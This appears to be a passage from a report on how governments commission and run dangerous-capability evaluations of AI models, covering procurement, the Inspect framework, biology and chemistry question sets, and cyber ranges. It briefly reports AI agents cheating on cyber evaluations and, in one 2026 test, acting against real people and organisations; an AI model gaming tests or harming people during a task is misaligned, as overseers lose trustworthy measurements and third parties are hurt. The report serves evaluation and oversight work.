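The mixture makes sense because an expert on biological threats may never have built an automated test, and a software engineer can't judge whether an answer about virology is dangerous. SecureBio (2026) describes its share as fitting existing tests into the Commission's framework, writing new ones for scenarios those tests don't cover, measuring how human experts perform, and building software to run the tests consistently. The work lasts three years, so if the €1.8 million figure still holds, the six organisations have on average about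 €100,000 a year each, which would not pay for many experts.

Technopolis Group, a policy consultancy, won the work on sociotechnical risks. The work runs to the end of 2028. Its partners include the Dutch research organisation TNO, the non-profit Algorithm Audit, and academics from Leiden and Oxford. The group will also design a technical compliance toolkit.

The cyber lot probably went to the consultancy Capgemini. Woollacott (2026) reports in *Capgemini to lead EU consortium for AI safety and cyber risk assessment* that the company will lead a European consortium under a programme that could result in compulsory technical audits before powerful models reach the EU market. The subject fits the lot, but the news came nine months after FAR.AI's, so it could concern a separate programme. It is less clear who leads the work on loss of control, manipulation and the agent software, although FAR.AI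 is a red-teaming subcontractor for the manipulation lot.

The British contract with Rethink Priorities is worth roughly as much as the three European lots whose values are known combined. The EU has far more legal power over developers than Britain does, but it is spending modestly on the tests it would need to use that power.

### One specification, line by line

DSIT's orders for cyber ranges are the clearest example of what a partner has to deliver. A cyber range is a simulated computer network on which people or models can practise attacks without harming anyone. DSIT ordered ranges resembling critical national infrastructure, the systems a country depends on, from Hack The Box, a British company that runs hacking exercises, for £590,500, and ranges resembling ordinary business networks from SpecOpsInc of Seattle for £999,600. The two specifications are nearly identical in wording (DSIT,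 2025; DSIT, 2025). The notices omit the number of ranges, so outsiders can't tell which supplier was cheaper per range.

The supplier had to design a **complex environment**, with a realistic network and scenarios for a complete attack. This guards against a suite of small puzzles, which would be weak evidence of how a model performs in real operations. A model that gets each of ten steps right 90% of the time would complete all ten only about 35% of the time, if the steps are independent. It would also have to work out which step comes next, which a puzzle usually makes clear.

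**Tasks within the environment.** DSIT wanted tasks that assess an agent, meaning a language model equipped with a scaffold, but told suppliers they did not have to build the agent. The tasks split a broad, vague question, such as whether the model could attack a network, into separate results. Because suppliers don't have to provide the agent, AISI can run the same one on ranges from both Hack The Box and SpecOpsInc. If each firm supplied its own, a model might do better on one firm's ranges only because that firm had written a better scaffold.

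The supplier had to give AISI a solver for each task, meaning a working solution that shows the task is possible. Without one, nobody can tell whether a model failed because it is weak or because the task is broken. Suppose a suite has 50 tasks and a mistake in the network makes ten of them impossible. A model that solves half of the working tasks solves 20, so it scores 40% instead of 50%. In a test of dangerous capabilities, a score that is too low is worse than one that is too high, because it makes the model look safer than it is.

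DSIT bars suppliers from trying out draft tasks on models that log what users type. A supplier will want to test a draft on a commercial model to see whether it is too easy, but if the company running the model keeps logs, it then has a copy of the secret task. Its staff could read the task, or the text could end up in a later model's training data. Because the strongest models are mostly available only through their developers, the supplier may have to judge the difficulty with a weaker model on its own computers, or with a model whose developer agrees to keep no logs.

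The **automatic grader** must give details of how well the model did, which allows the partial credit that AISI wants from its tests. It also guards against slow and inconsistent marking. If AISI ran 20 tasks ten times on each of five models, an expert marking the 1,000 attempts by hand would need 500 hours at half an hour each, and more time for each new model.

**Human baselines and estimates of expertise** show how worrying a model's success is. Success at a task that a beginner could do in an hour is hardly alarming, but AISI's national security partners will want to know if a model can do one that takes an experienced attacker a week. The specification covers both measured baselines and estimates. Estimates are much cheaper, since measuring a baseline for a two-day scenario with only ten participants would take 20 days of expert time. But an estimate is the supplier's opinion, and the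 supplier has some reason to rate its own tasks as difficult.

The environment has to work with Inspect, AISI's own software for running evaluations, so that the parts of the suite fit together.

### Inspect as the common format

AISI released Inspect in May 2024. It sends a task to a model, lets the model use tools over several steps, scores the outcome and keeps a detailed log. Suppliers can write a task for Inspect without knowing which model will be tested on it.

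A common format saves more work as the suite grows. Suppose eight suppliers each write tests in their own format and AISI wants to run them on models from ten developers. AISI might need a separate connection for every pair, or 80 in all. With a common format, it needs only one connection to Inspect for each supplier and each developer, or 18 in all. OECD's *Inspect*, an entry in a catalogue of AI tools, also notes that evaluators can reuse components from one evaluation in another. For example, a grader for one range can be used for a second with small changes.

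In Inspect's documentation, "solver" means the code that steers the model through a task, but in DSIT's cyber specification it means the supplied solution.

Inspect is now widely used outside the institute. AISI reports that over 240 people have contributed to the main software and that a companion collection offers more than 200 ready-made evaluations. Apollo Research, the partner behind the insider-trading demonstration, switched from its own system to Inspect after a three-month trial, citing "features which would take us months to build ourselves". METR built its evaluation platform on Inspect. Other governments also use Inspect, though AISI doesn't name them, and sharing the same software makes it easier for them to exchange tests.

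In June 2026 AISI released more of its methods and software as an Engineering Playbook. The Playbook has five layers:

- *Evaluate* is the framework for running and scoring tests, which includes Inspect.
- *Isolate* covers containment, so that a model working with untrusted code can't do harm outside the test.
- *Connect* handles the calls to developers' models, with an audit trail and control of costs.
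- *Run* gives researchers their machines, data and computing power.
- *Scale* is for running the largest open-weight models, which need something close to a supercomputer.

AISI publishes the software where it can, but not the secret tasks. A university group can therefore prepare a test in the right format before it has a contract, which should help new suppliers enter the market. Evaluators elsewhere can also copy a single layer without adopting the rest.

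However, a fault in a shared tool can affect everyone who uses it. If a version of Inspect cut off models' answers too early, for example, every organisation using that version would get scores that were too low. Having many users makes such a fault easier to find, and the open code lets outsiders trace it. A common format also doesn't make scores comparable by itself. A model that solves 60% of Hack The Box's tasks and 60% of SpecOpsInc's is equally good at both only if the tasks are equally hard, which has to be judged from the human baselines.

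### From brief to acceptance

Bids for the Hack The Box contract closed on 4 October 2024. AISI's director and the company's chief operating officer signed the order on 12 December, and work began on 2 January 2025. The terms appear in DSIT's *DPS Schedule 6 (Order Form Template and Order Schedules)* (2024), a heavily redacted order form.

The company first had to sign a security aspects letter, which sets out what information is sensitive and how a supplier must handle it. It could send its first invoice after a preparatory phase. It could then bill for each scenario on delivery, but the department would approve payment only once the scenario was successfully complete. If a supplier fails halfway through such a contract, the government has paid only for the preparation and the scenarios that work.

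DSIT also set a punctuality standard, under which missing two agreed deliverables or milestones in a month counted as a critical failure. The parties put off setting penalties for poor service until the preparatory phase, and the form still has "Insert £value" where the cap on those penalties should be. Other schedules cover key staff, business continuity and the handover at the end of the contract. The handover terms would matter if AISI wanted another firm to maintain the ranges.

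The public form does not define "successful completion", but AISI can check a task against the specification. It can run the supplied solution, which should get full marks from the grader, and submit an empty attempt, which should get none. It can also ask someone of the stated skill to try the task without seeing the solution. If that person takes ten minutes to finish a task the supplier estimated would take two days, either the estimate is wrong or the network has an unintended shortcut.

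The order form lists an expiry date of 31 March 2025, but the award notice that DSIT published three weeks before that date lists 30 June. The department may have extended the contract or just entered a different date.

AISI keeps several parts of the work. It chooses which threats matter, so RAND Europe received attack scenarios that AISI had already prioritised. It can supply its own agent for the cyber ranges. It also holds the agreements that give it access to developers' unreleased models, and it decides what to tell the developer, the government and the public. A supplier can therefore deliver a complete test without learning how any particular model performed on it.

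The EU gives contractors more of the work. FAR.AI will assess advanced models as well as provide the tests, and Technopolis Group will run evaluations when the AI Office requests them. Only the Commission can act on the results, by demanding changes or imposing a fine. In a dispute, though, its case could depend heavily on a contractor's work, and it would need staff who understood that work well enough to defend it.

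### Partners with more than one client

Some firms that write tests for governments also work for the companies that governments test. Signature Science (2025), which holds one of the American agreements, says its threat experts collaborate with AI developers on red teaming. It began offering this kind of advice in 2023, two years before the agreement. Pattern Labs, since renamed Irregular, helped run tests in which some of the security incidents of 2026 happened.

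A partner that also advises a developer could undermine the evaluation without being dishonest. An expert who has written a secret task for a government will still remember it when advising the developer, and might steer the developer towards the weakness it tests. The developer could then train its model to refuse or fail that sort of question. Suppose the partner wrote 20 tasks in a suite of 100, and the model's true success rate is 40%. If the model now fails all 20, its score drops to 32% and the government underestimates its ability. If the tasks and their answers had instead leaked into the training data, the model might solve all 20 and score 52%, which would overstate its ability.

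Partners may also hesitate to produce a test that embarrasses a large developer, because the developer can offer them far more paid work than a small institute can.

The usual objection to banning partners from working for developers is that it would exclude the people best able to do the job. Experts learn how models fail by spending time with them, and developers pay for much of that time. This is a good reason to hire partners who also work for developers, but they still need supervision. A government can divide the work among several firms and compare a model's results on each firm's tasks. If the model does much worse on one firm's tasks than on similar tasks from another, the difference is worth investigating. This works only if AISI has enough comparable tasks to tell a leak from chance.

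The written rules are fairly general. The order with Hack The Box incorporates the government's standard Core Terms, which require suppliers to avoid conflicts of interest and report any that arise. DSIT also included schedules on security and commercially sensitive information, but none specifically about work for AI developers, though one of the redacted special terms might cover it. The European Commission's AI Office has held a workshop on the qualifications and independence of outside evaluators and published a report of it, *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. The report isn't binding, but it could be the basis for firmer rules.

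Each government could make a simple improvement by publishing, alongside the contract, whether the partner does paid work for any developer whose models the tests will cover. This would reveal nothing about the tasks.

Conflicts can also arise within a single contract. Pattern Labs had to argue that its own plan was comprehensive, and SecureBio will both write tests for the Commission and carry out quality assurance. Authors are often good at finding errors in their own work but poor at noticing what they never thought to include, so a second supplier or the evaluator's own staff should check for omissions.

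### One supplier's tests in several suites

SecureBio calls its European work its second major government contract for such tests, after the American one. It plans to add established tests, including its Virology Capabilities Test, to the European Commission's framework. Deloitte has built chemistry and biology tests in Britain, and its American consulting firm holds one of the agreements with NIST.

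A test that experts have already tried and corrected is usually better than a new one, and two governments that use it can compare their results directly. Reusing a test is also cheaper, which matters given the sums in the European tender.

When governments use the same test, agreement between their results is weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose a test has a 10% chance of missing a real danger. If two governments used independent tests of this quality, both would miss the danger only 1% of the time. If they use the same test, the chance stays at about 10%, even though the public hears of two reassuring results. Sharing a test also exposes its questions to more people.

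The Commission has partly allowed for this by also ordering private tests, and SecureBio will design some new tests to fill gaps in the existing ones. But new tests from the same experts may miss the same things. The best arrangement is probably a shared core of tests for comparison and a separate private set written by different people, if a government can find them.

### Is the market too small?

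How easily a government can find other people depends on the field. The number of bids for five British contracts gives some idea.

| Work | Winner | Bids |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber tests, safeguards and advice | Pattern Labs | 1 |
| Laboratory trial | Imperial College Projects | 2 |
| Chemistry and biology evaluations (£950,000) | Deloitte | 3 |
| Biology benchmarks (£400,000) | Deloitte | 4 |
| Cyber and autonomy partner | Rethink Priorities | 18 |

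The single bid for the Pattern Labs contract is weak evidence that few firms can do this work, because the department didn't invite any others. The chemistry and biology contract is stronger evidence, because AISI held an open competition worth almost a million pounds and received only three bids. A firm that wins early contracts also gains experience that few rivals can match, so it is likely to win again.

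Competition looks much stronger in cyber and autonomy, where DSIT received 18 bids for the £5 million contract, 13 of them from small or medium-sized firms. The contract's size and its wide scope, which includes research as well as tests, may have attracted some of the bidders. Cyber security also has a large commercial industry, whereas few customers other than governments and AI developers will pay for a test of whether a model helps a novice in a laboratory.

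Even when many firms bid, a few can win much of the money. The twelve British contracts with known values total about £12.6 million, and Rethink Priorities won about 44% of that through two of them. If it lost its key staff, or a dispute ended a contract, AISI would have trouble replacing it quickly. Another firm could keep the existing tests running with the supplied solutions, the Inspect format and a proper handover. These would help much less with writing new tests, which requires experts who may by then have taken jobs with AI developers.

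## How chemical and biological misuse is tested

Asking a model for instructions and checking them is not a safe way to find out whether it would help someone make a chemical or biological weapon. Specialists would need a correct version to compare the answer with, and somebody would have to confirm that it worked. This marking guide would be more dangerous than most answers a model could give, because experts would have vetted it, and a leak could cause the harm the test is meant to prevent.

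Evaluators use tasks from peaceful science as proxies for dangerous ones. Much laboratory skill is general, and working out why an experiment failed takes similar knowledge whether the purpose is good or bad. According to Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test covers laboratory methods and troubleshooting that could have harmful uses but leaves out explicitly hazardous material. Scale AI and the American centre built their chemistry test set, DualChem, around ambiguous cases. Scale's research lead told FedScoop that the same process could yield a good material or a bad one.

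A proxy can overstate or understate how dangerous a model is. A model may know far more about common procedures, which textbooks cover widely, than about rare ones, so a proxy built on common procedures would make it look more dangerous than it is. The model would look safer than it is if the harmful work needed less skill than the proxy.

### Building a question set

In *Early Insights from Developing Question-Answer Evaluations for Frontier AI*, Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen describe how AISI writes its question sets. Specialists draft the questions and the grading guidance, and evaluators then look for the prompts and tools that bring out each model's best performance. The evaluators also set up an automatic grader and collect answers from people for comparison.

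A good question should be clear, new to the AI model, and worded as the user in the risk model would word it. Question writers often wrote exam questions instead, but a real novice is more likely to describe what happened and ask for help, perhaps revealing a misconception.

An invented item about food colouring shows the process:

"I dissolved blue food colouring in water at 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 milligrams per litre and used a basic school instrument to measure how much light each solution absorbed. I got 0.2, 0.4, 0.8, 1.6 and 2.4. I expected 3.2 for the last one. What probably went wrong, and what should I do?"

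The likely answer is that the last solution is too dark. The absorbance scale is logarithmic, and a reading of 3.2 means that less than a thousandth of the light gets through, which a basic instrument can't distinguish from stray light. The specialist who wrote the question gives one point for each of five components:

1. The first four readings double as they should, so the method works up to that point.
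2. The last solution is too dark for the instrument.
3. The student should dilute it and measure it again.
4. The student must then multiply the result by the dilution factor.
5. The new reading will show whether the student also made up the solution wrongly. After a fourfold dilution, a correct solution should read 0.8. A solution that really contained only 12 milligrams per litre would read 0.6.

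A second specialist reviews the item and might object that a thinner container would work as well as dilution. The third and fourth points must then allow for either method, or the grader will mark down a correct answer. AISI typically runs two or three rounds in which people or AI systems answer the questions and the writers revise the question and the guidance together. If graders struggle to mark an answer, the guidance probably needs revising.

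Suppose a model replies, "Your last solution is too concentrated for the instrument. Dilute it fourfold and measure it again." The reply earns the second and third points, for a score of 0.4. AISI's published grading template is coarser. Its grades are correct, partially correct, incorrect and no answer, and this reply would count as partially correct. An all-or-nothing rule would give it zero.

The reply could also mislead the student, who reads 0.8 after diluting the solution fourfold and may conclude that the original contained 4 milligrams per litre, when it contained 16. An answer missing only the fourth component would score 0.8 and could still leave the student wrong by a factor of four. AISI's template partly deals with this by having the grader mark critically misleading answers as incorrect, but a rubric that only adds up points can give a high score to advice that doesn't work.

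Large rubrics take a lot of expert time. OpenAI's *Introducing LifeSciBench* lists 453 expert reviewers and 19,020 rubric criteria, about 25 per task, for 750 tasks in peaceful life science.

AISI usually collects five answers to each question and averages the grades. It tunes its prompts on separate questions, so the final score comes from questions the prompts were not designed for. An automatic grader marks most answers, after experts have graded a sample to check it. Refusals are counted separately because a model that won't answer may still know the answer. Reflection AI found that its model Beam scored 37.9% on one biology test while refusing 4.9% of the time. Counting only the answers it attempted, Beam scored 39.8%.

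The last step is to collect human answers, and the results depend heavily on who answers and under what conditions. Experts with plenty of time and web access show roughly the best that people can do, while hurried novices are closer to ordinary users. Payment also affects the results. When AISI considered paying people a fee per answer and a bonus for each correct one, it found that some would type a short wrong answer to a hard question and move on, which lowers the human score and makes the model look better by comparison. For large experiments, AISI now asks colleagues to try to cheat its payment scheme before it recruits anyone, which Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen call "red teaming" the incentives.

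### What each format reveals

**Multiple-choice questions** are the easiest to mark, but the answer options help the model a lot. With four options, guessing scores 25% on average, and a model that can rule out two wrong answers scores 50% without knowing the right one. The second version of the Virology Capabilities Test makes guessing much harder by giving four to ten statements per question and requiring the model to select all the true ones and no others. A random selection is right one time in 16 with four statements and one time in 1,024 with ten.

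This rule also lowers the scores of knowledgeable people. If every question has seven statements, an expert with an independent 80% chance of judging each one correctly would get about 21% of the questions right, while a model with a 92% chance would get about 56%. These figures are close to the scores of the experts and the best model in Reflection AI's tests. The model's score is more than twice the experts', although on these assumptions the difference per statement is only 12 percentage points.

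A multiple-choice test can't show whether a model would have thought of the right explanation by itself. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) notes that OpenAI turned one multiple-choice set on laboratory protocols into open-ended questions to make it harder and more realistic.

**Open-ended questions** are closer to how people use a chatbot, and AISI relies on them more. The model gets no list of options and typically answers in 100 to 400 words. That is long enough to diagnose one problem but too short to show whether the model can plan a whole experiment.

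**Long planning tasks** fill that gap. In one example from *Long-Form Tasks* (Pencharz, Flesch and Sandbrink), the model must write instructions for modifying a petunia to resist a pesticide without the change spreading to other plants through pollen. A good plan would take an expert several hours and run to more than 3,000 tokens (words and word fragments), about ten times the length of an ordinary answer.

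The rubric runs from 0 to 10. Each level includes all the requirements of the levels below it, and the grader stops at the first level the plan fails to meet. A plan that scores below 5 lacks something essential and would not work. This avoids the problem with the food-colouring rubric, where a useless answer could get most of the points. But two plans that miss the same early step both score 2, even if one is otherwise excellent and the other poor, so AISI also gives partial credit for each component.

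A grader will mark down a plan that uses a sound method missing from the rubric. Graders can also be too generous. AISI's automatic grader passed 86% of the petunia plans from OpenAI's o1-preview, the strongest model it tested. When human experts checked a small sample of passing plans from the tests, they lowered the grades of more than 70%. A written plan also leaves out trial and error, which Pencharz and colleagues consider a likely bottleneck in real laboratory work.

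The AI Security Institute tests **troubleshooting from images** by giving models pictures with questions phrased as a novice would ask them, for instance about contamination or an equipment reading. This tests whether a model can help someone who lacks the words to describe a problem, but not whether a novice would notice the problem or photograph it clearly enough.

### From 5% to past the experts

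In the earliest series of results that AISI published, models' scores on 101 microbiology questions rose from about 5% to 60% between 2021 and 2023. AISI did not publish an expert score alongside them.

In May 2024, AISI published results for five models already in public use. It tested them on more than 600 private questions about biology and chemistry, this time with a human baseline. Experts answered the same questions with web search and up to an hour, according to Data Phoenix's *AISI finds leading LLMs are still vulnerable to jailbreaking*. Three models did about as well as the experts, one did slightly worse, and the last gave many incomplete or partly correct answers.

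The Virology Capabilities Test followed in spring 2025. SecureBio built it with the Center for AI Safety, MIT's Media Lab and the Brazilian university UFABC. eWeek reported that it had 322 questions on fundamental, tacit and visual knowledge. Tacit knowledge is what people learn from colleagues rather than from papers. In a typical question, a researcher describes an experiment, its conditions and what went wrong, then asks for the most likely cause.

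Chow reported in *AI Outsmarts Virus Experts in the Lab, Raising Biohazard Fears* that virologists with PhD-level training scored an average of 22.1% on questions in their own fields, while OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 37.6%. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved from 26.9% to 33.6% between its June and October 2024 versions. Justen (2025) also found dramatic improvement between late 2022 and April 2025 after testing 27 models on eight benchmarks in *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*.

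By its December 2025 Trends Report, the AI Security Institute had two private sets of more than 280 open-ended questions each, one on biology and one on chemistry. Experts scored 38% on the biology set and 48% on the chemistry set. In 2022, models scored 40% below the experts in biology, or about 23%. Models passed the biology experts in early 2024, and by 2025 the best model scored 60% above them, or about 61%. Chemistry scores were catching up quickly. On biology troubleshooting questions, experts scored 44% and the best models did almost 90% better, scoring above 80%.

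"Expert" is a little loose here. Members of the baseline group had PhDs in relevant subjects or equivalent professional experience, and the institute's example of such experience is at least four years in biosecurity policy. Someone with that policy background may know a great deal about the risks without having done an experiment recently. The institute doesn't say how many such people were in the group, so it is hard to tell whether they lowered the baseline.

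The institute also reports that models now outperform PhD-level experts at writing protocols, the step-by-step instructions for an experiment. It first saw models write feasible protocols in late 2024, and it had some carried out in a laboratory to check the rubric scores. The text of the Trends Report gives no expert score for this task, so the claim is harder to assess than the one about questions. In a related study, the odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times as high for non-experts with a frontier model as for non-experts with only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). For example, if 20% of the internet-only group had succeeded, that ratio would mean about 54% of the group with a model had succeeded.

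The 2026 virology figures are higher, with the latest models scoring between 55% and 61% on the Virology Capabilities Test, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. Novices who took the test with a model's help scored only 28%, though they may have used older models. Either way, a model's own score is a poor guide to how much it will help a beginner.

Reflection AI published a wider comparison in November 2026, covering Beam and 12 other open-weight models on four SecureBio tests.

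| Test | Questions | Expert mark | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 200 | 33% | 59.3% |
| Virology Capabilities Test, version 2, text only | 107 | 21.1% | 56.4% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 100 | 31% | 61% |
| World-Class Biology | 96 | 14% | 47.9% |

The expert mark for the virology test is the score that experts achieved. For the other tests, it is a score that SecureBio says is higher than the median or average expert's. The virology result leaves out the 172 questions that need images, which make up more than 60% of the test, so it isn't comparable with the 2025 scores. The comparison also excludes the leading closed models.

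DualChem appears harder, or at least less familiar to the models. FedScoop reports that Scale ran about 30 frontier models on it, and they were generally right about half the time, with the best at about 67%. The models answered most of the questions that they recognised could have a harmful use.

### When models pass the experts

A question set can still be useful after models pass the expert baseline. A set on which experts score 38% and the best model scores 61%, for example, leaves plenty of room for improvement. But once every leading model beats the experts, finding that another one does too adds little information, so evaluators need a different reference point.

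Evaluators could use a stronger human baseline by comparing models with teams of experts instead of individuals. The latest models score about the same as teams of top virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, according to Hindustan Times, while individual experts average 22%. Teams may be the fairer comparison for assessing misuse by a well-funded group, and individual experts for misuse by a single actor.

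A question set stops distinguishing between models when their scores bunch together. On the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, the five leading models scored between 60% and 61%. On a 100-question test, one percentage point is one question, so the ranking means very little. Scores can bunch well below 100%. Suppose every current model answers the same 55 of 100 questions correctly and none answers another 30 correctly. Only the remaining 15 can distinguish the models, so every score will fall between 55% and 70%.

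Those 30 unanswered questions might be very hard, or their answer keys might be wrong, in which case a model that gives a better answer than the key will lose the mark. Somebody has to check, and this gets harder as models improve because the available experts do worse on the test than the models.

Writing harder questions doesn't always solve this problem, because questions that are hard for people aren't always hard for models. World-Class Biology requires rare expert knowledge, and a score of 14% is enough to beat the average PhD-level biologist, but the best model in Reflection AI's comparison got nearly half the questions right. Scores on new questions also can't be compared directly with earlier scores. If AISI replaced its biology set, a lower score would not mean that models had become worse. To compare results across the two sets, AISI would have to run some older models on the new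 set or keep some of the old questions.

Another remedy is to use different kinds of tests. The AI Security Institute plans to measure how well models generate hypotheses, design experiments and predict their outcomes. It also runs laboratory trials with novices, which don't depend on an answer key.

### What a benchmark report should disclose

A score of 61% could mean almost anything if the reader doesn't know who wrote the questions, how the grader marked them or which experts the model beat. STREAM is a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological benchmarks. Its authors include researchers from METR, SecureBio, the governance research group GovAI and Stanford University. They consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. The first version has six headings:

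- Threat relevance: the capability and threat the test is about, the results that would establish or rule out a dangerous capability, and a sample question with an answer.
- Construction and grading: the number and type of questions, how the writers made and checked the grading criteria, and who or what did the grading. If a model did it, the report should say whether anyone compared its grades with those of people or other models.
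- Elicitation: the exact version of the model, which safeguards were active, and how evaluators tried to get its best performance.
- Model performance: typical and maximum scores, the number of runs, the uncertainty, and results under other test conditions.
- Baseline: who the human participants were, how evaluators recruited and motivated them, and how their test differed from the model's. If there was no human baseline, the report should explain why and offer another comparison.
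- Interpretation: what the developer concludes, what evidence would prove it wrong, how it expects performance to change soon, how long staff had to consider the results before release, and any notable disagreements among them.

Some details of these evaluations could help a malicious reader. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that developers leave out sensitive details, give them to an independent third party such as a government institute, and publish a statement from that party. The public then has to trust the third party instead of the developer, which is an improvement if the third party has seen the questions and had time to examine them.

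STREAM covers the quality of the reporting, not the quality of the test. A developer could comply fully while describing an easy test with a weak baseline, though readers could notice this from the report. AISI's Trends Report gives the size of its question sets, the expert scores and the number of repeats, but does not name the models tested. That is reasonable for a report on trends, but readers would need more to judge a particular model.

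The interpretation heading may be the most important now that models routinely beat experts. Reflection AI rates Beam's biological risk as "Limited", even though Beam had the highest score on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, 30 points above the expert mark. It gives this rating because it defines risk by what a model adds to comparable open-weight models, several of which scored almost as well. The position is coherent, but it means a high score alone can't raise the rating while competitors score about the same. STREAM's criteria include whether a report states the conditions under which such a conclusion would be wrong and discloses whether the developer registered them in advance.

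## How offensive cyber capability is tested

AISI first measured cyber capability in 2023, in a project with Trail of Bits that relied on expert opinion. The firm's specialists scored tasks such as finding a vulnerability and getting data out of the victim's network. AISI thought the models available then might let novices finish a few such tasks faster.

The experts' scores were weak evidence about novices because nobody had watched a novice try. An expert might give a model's help 6 out of 10, but that score doesn't show whether a novice with a search engine would have managed 5, in which case the model adds very little, or 1, in which case it adds a lot. Experts may also misjudge what a novice can follow, since a novice may get stuck on a step that an expert takes without thinking.

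AISI asked a model to invent a persona for a simulated social network, and the result was highly convincing. Many people could invent a convincing persona in an afternoon, but with the model, one user could produce thousands with little effort. Rating how convincing each persona is would not measure this advantage.

AISI then moved from probing models in chat to tests that a model passes or fails on a working computer system. Such tests suit computer security better than biology, because evaluators can't let a model help make a real pathogen but can let it break into a practice network while a program records how far it gets. The tests still carry risk. In one routine cyber test in 2026, AISI found that agents had acted against real people and organisations.

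### Capture-the-flag tasks

In a capture-the-flag task, a model must exploit a weakness in a practice system to read a hidden piece of text, called the flag. A program can check the flag instantly, without a rubric or an expert marker.

Models can't raise their scores by guessing, as they can on multiple-choice tests, because a random flag of 16 lower-case letters has about 4 × 10²² possible values. Evaluators can therefore let a model submit many answers and tell it whether each one is right. But a correct flag doesn't show how the model found it, and AISI has found cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations, so someone also has to read the logs.

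The AI Security Institute (AISI) sorts its tasks by the experience a person would need to solve them. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) describes a suite of 96 tasks, 70 of which allow comparison with older models. Those 70 include 18 for people with a technical background but little knowledge of security, 25 for apprentices with roughly one to three years' experience, 19 for practitioners with three to ten years, and 8 for experts with more than ten. Because there are only eight expert tasks, each one accounts for 12.5 percentage points of the expert score. The labels have changed slightly since AISI's Trends Report of December 2025, which described an apprentice as someone with less than a year's experience.

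Models have moved up these difficulty levels quickly. They reached apprentice level in 2023, and none could complete an expert-level task before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of attempts at expert-level tasks, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

A flag is all or nothing, so a model that does nine-tenths of the work scores zero, the same as one that does nothing. Each task also tests a skill in isolation. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* notes that models often do well on single tasks but fail when they have to put them in order or recover from their own mistakes. Task-only tests seem more likely to overestimate operational risk, since a model that can't link its skills is less dangerous than its scores on separate tasks suggest. Irregular, formerly Pattern Labs, concludes instead that they underestimate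 it, but the company builds scenario tests and so has an interest in the answer. A suite made up only of separate tasks would still miss this weakness in models, and wouldn't show when a new model had overcome it.

### Cyber ranges and "The Last Ones"

Cyber ranges, the simulated networks that AISI's parent department ordered from outside suppliers, test whether a model can link many steps into one attack. AISI's best-known range, "The Last Ones", imitates a company's network. It has about 20 machines on four subnets (separate sections of the network) and a 32-step attack path, from first exploring the network to taking full control of it. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. The model starts with access to the network, so the range doesn't test whether it could break in.

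AISI writes that it built the range and names no outside builder. The contract with SpecOpsInc was for networks of roughly this kind, so a supplier may have contributed, but AISI doesn't connect the contract to the range.

The range has no defenders or defensive software, and a model is not penalized for actions that would set off alarms in a real company.

| Model | Results published | Average steps (of 32) | Complete attacks |
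|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April 2026 | 16 | None |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | – | 6 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | – | 3 of 10 |
| GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | 11 | None |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 17 | 1 of 10 |

The May results come from AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. The latest results are in UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a study of a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. By then, four publicly released closed models had completed the range, and the two best had done so in six and seven of their ten attempts. The most capable American models averaged 28.5 steps, which leaves little room for higher scores.

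Ten attempts is a small sample, so chance may explain part of the difference between the two versions of Mythos Preview. But the newer version also completed AISI's second range, "Cooling Tower", which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10 attempts. Both versions have the same name, so evaluators need to specify which one they tested.

### What partial credit adds

Counting the steps a model completes gives partial credit and distinguishes models that would get the same result on a pass/fail test. Neither Opus 4.6 nor GLM-5.2 finished "The Last Ones", but Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps and GLM-5.2 averaged 11. AISI also marks milestones, which show what an attacker would have gained by reaching each one.

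In April, Mythos Preview's ten attempts added up to about 220 steps. The three complete attacks took 96 of these, so the seven failures averaged nearly 18 steps each, more than half of the 32 in a complete attack.

Small gains in reliability at each step greatly increase a model's chance of completing all 32. If the steps were independent and equally hard, a model that got each one right 96.3% of the time would complete 3 attempts in 10, and one that got each right 98.4% of the time would complete 6 in 10. But the steps clearly aren't equally hard. At 96.3% per step, a model would average about 18 steps, while Mythos Preview averaged 22 and also completed 3 attempts in 10.

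Steps are therefore a rough measure of progress. Going from step 16 to step 22 may be much harder or much easier than going from step 1 to step 7. The steps also come in sequence, so a model that gets stuck on one is not tested on the later ones. The first version of Mythos Preview failed on "Cooling Tower", which involves operational technology, the systems that control physical equipment. But it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so AISI did not conclude that the model was bad at attacking industrial systems. An evaluator could test this by starting the model beyond the point where it gets stuck.

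AISI notes that a model may stall at a particular step because it lacks the security skill that step requires, or because it can't sustain a long plan. The distinction matters for forecasting, since a better scaffold might fix a planning problem in weeks.

### Why one weak skill says little about another

Kimi K3 shows how uneven a model's cyber skills can be. UK AISI and CAISI ran it on ExploitBench, a public test from Carnegie Mellon University with 41 real vulnerabilities in Chrome's JavaScript engine. Models get credit for each stage of turning a vulnerability into a working exploit. Kimi K3 didn't reach the final and most serious stage on any of the 41, while the most capable models reached it on an average of 20. Yet Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in "The Last Ones" once, which might have surprised someone who had seen only its ExploitBench result.

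DeepSeek's V4-Pro, by contrast, matches Claude Opus 4.5 on AISI's separate tasks but performs worse than the weaker Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the cyber range.

An average score can hide differences between skills. If a suite has equal numbers of web and cryptography tasks, a model that solves 90% of the web tasks and 10% of the cryptography tasks has the same average as one that solves half of each, but the first model is more useful to a criminal who only attacks websites. Refusals can also distort the score for a single skill. V4-Pro occasionally refused tasks, mostly in reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code).

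### How the token budget changes the score

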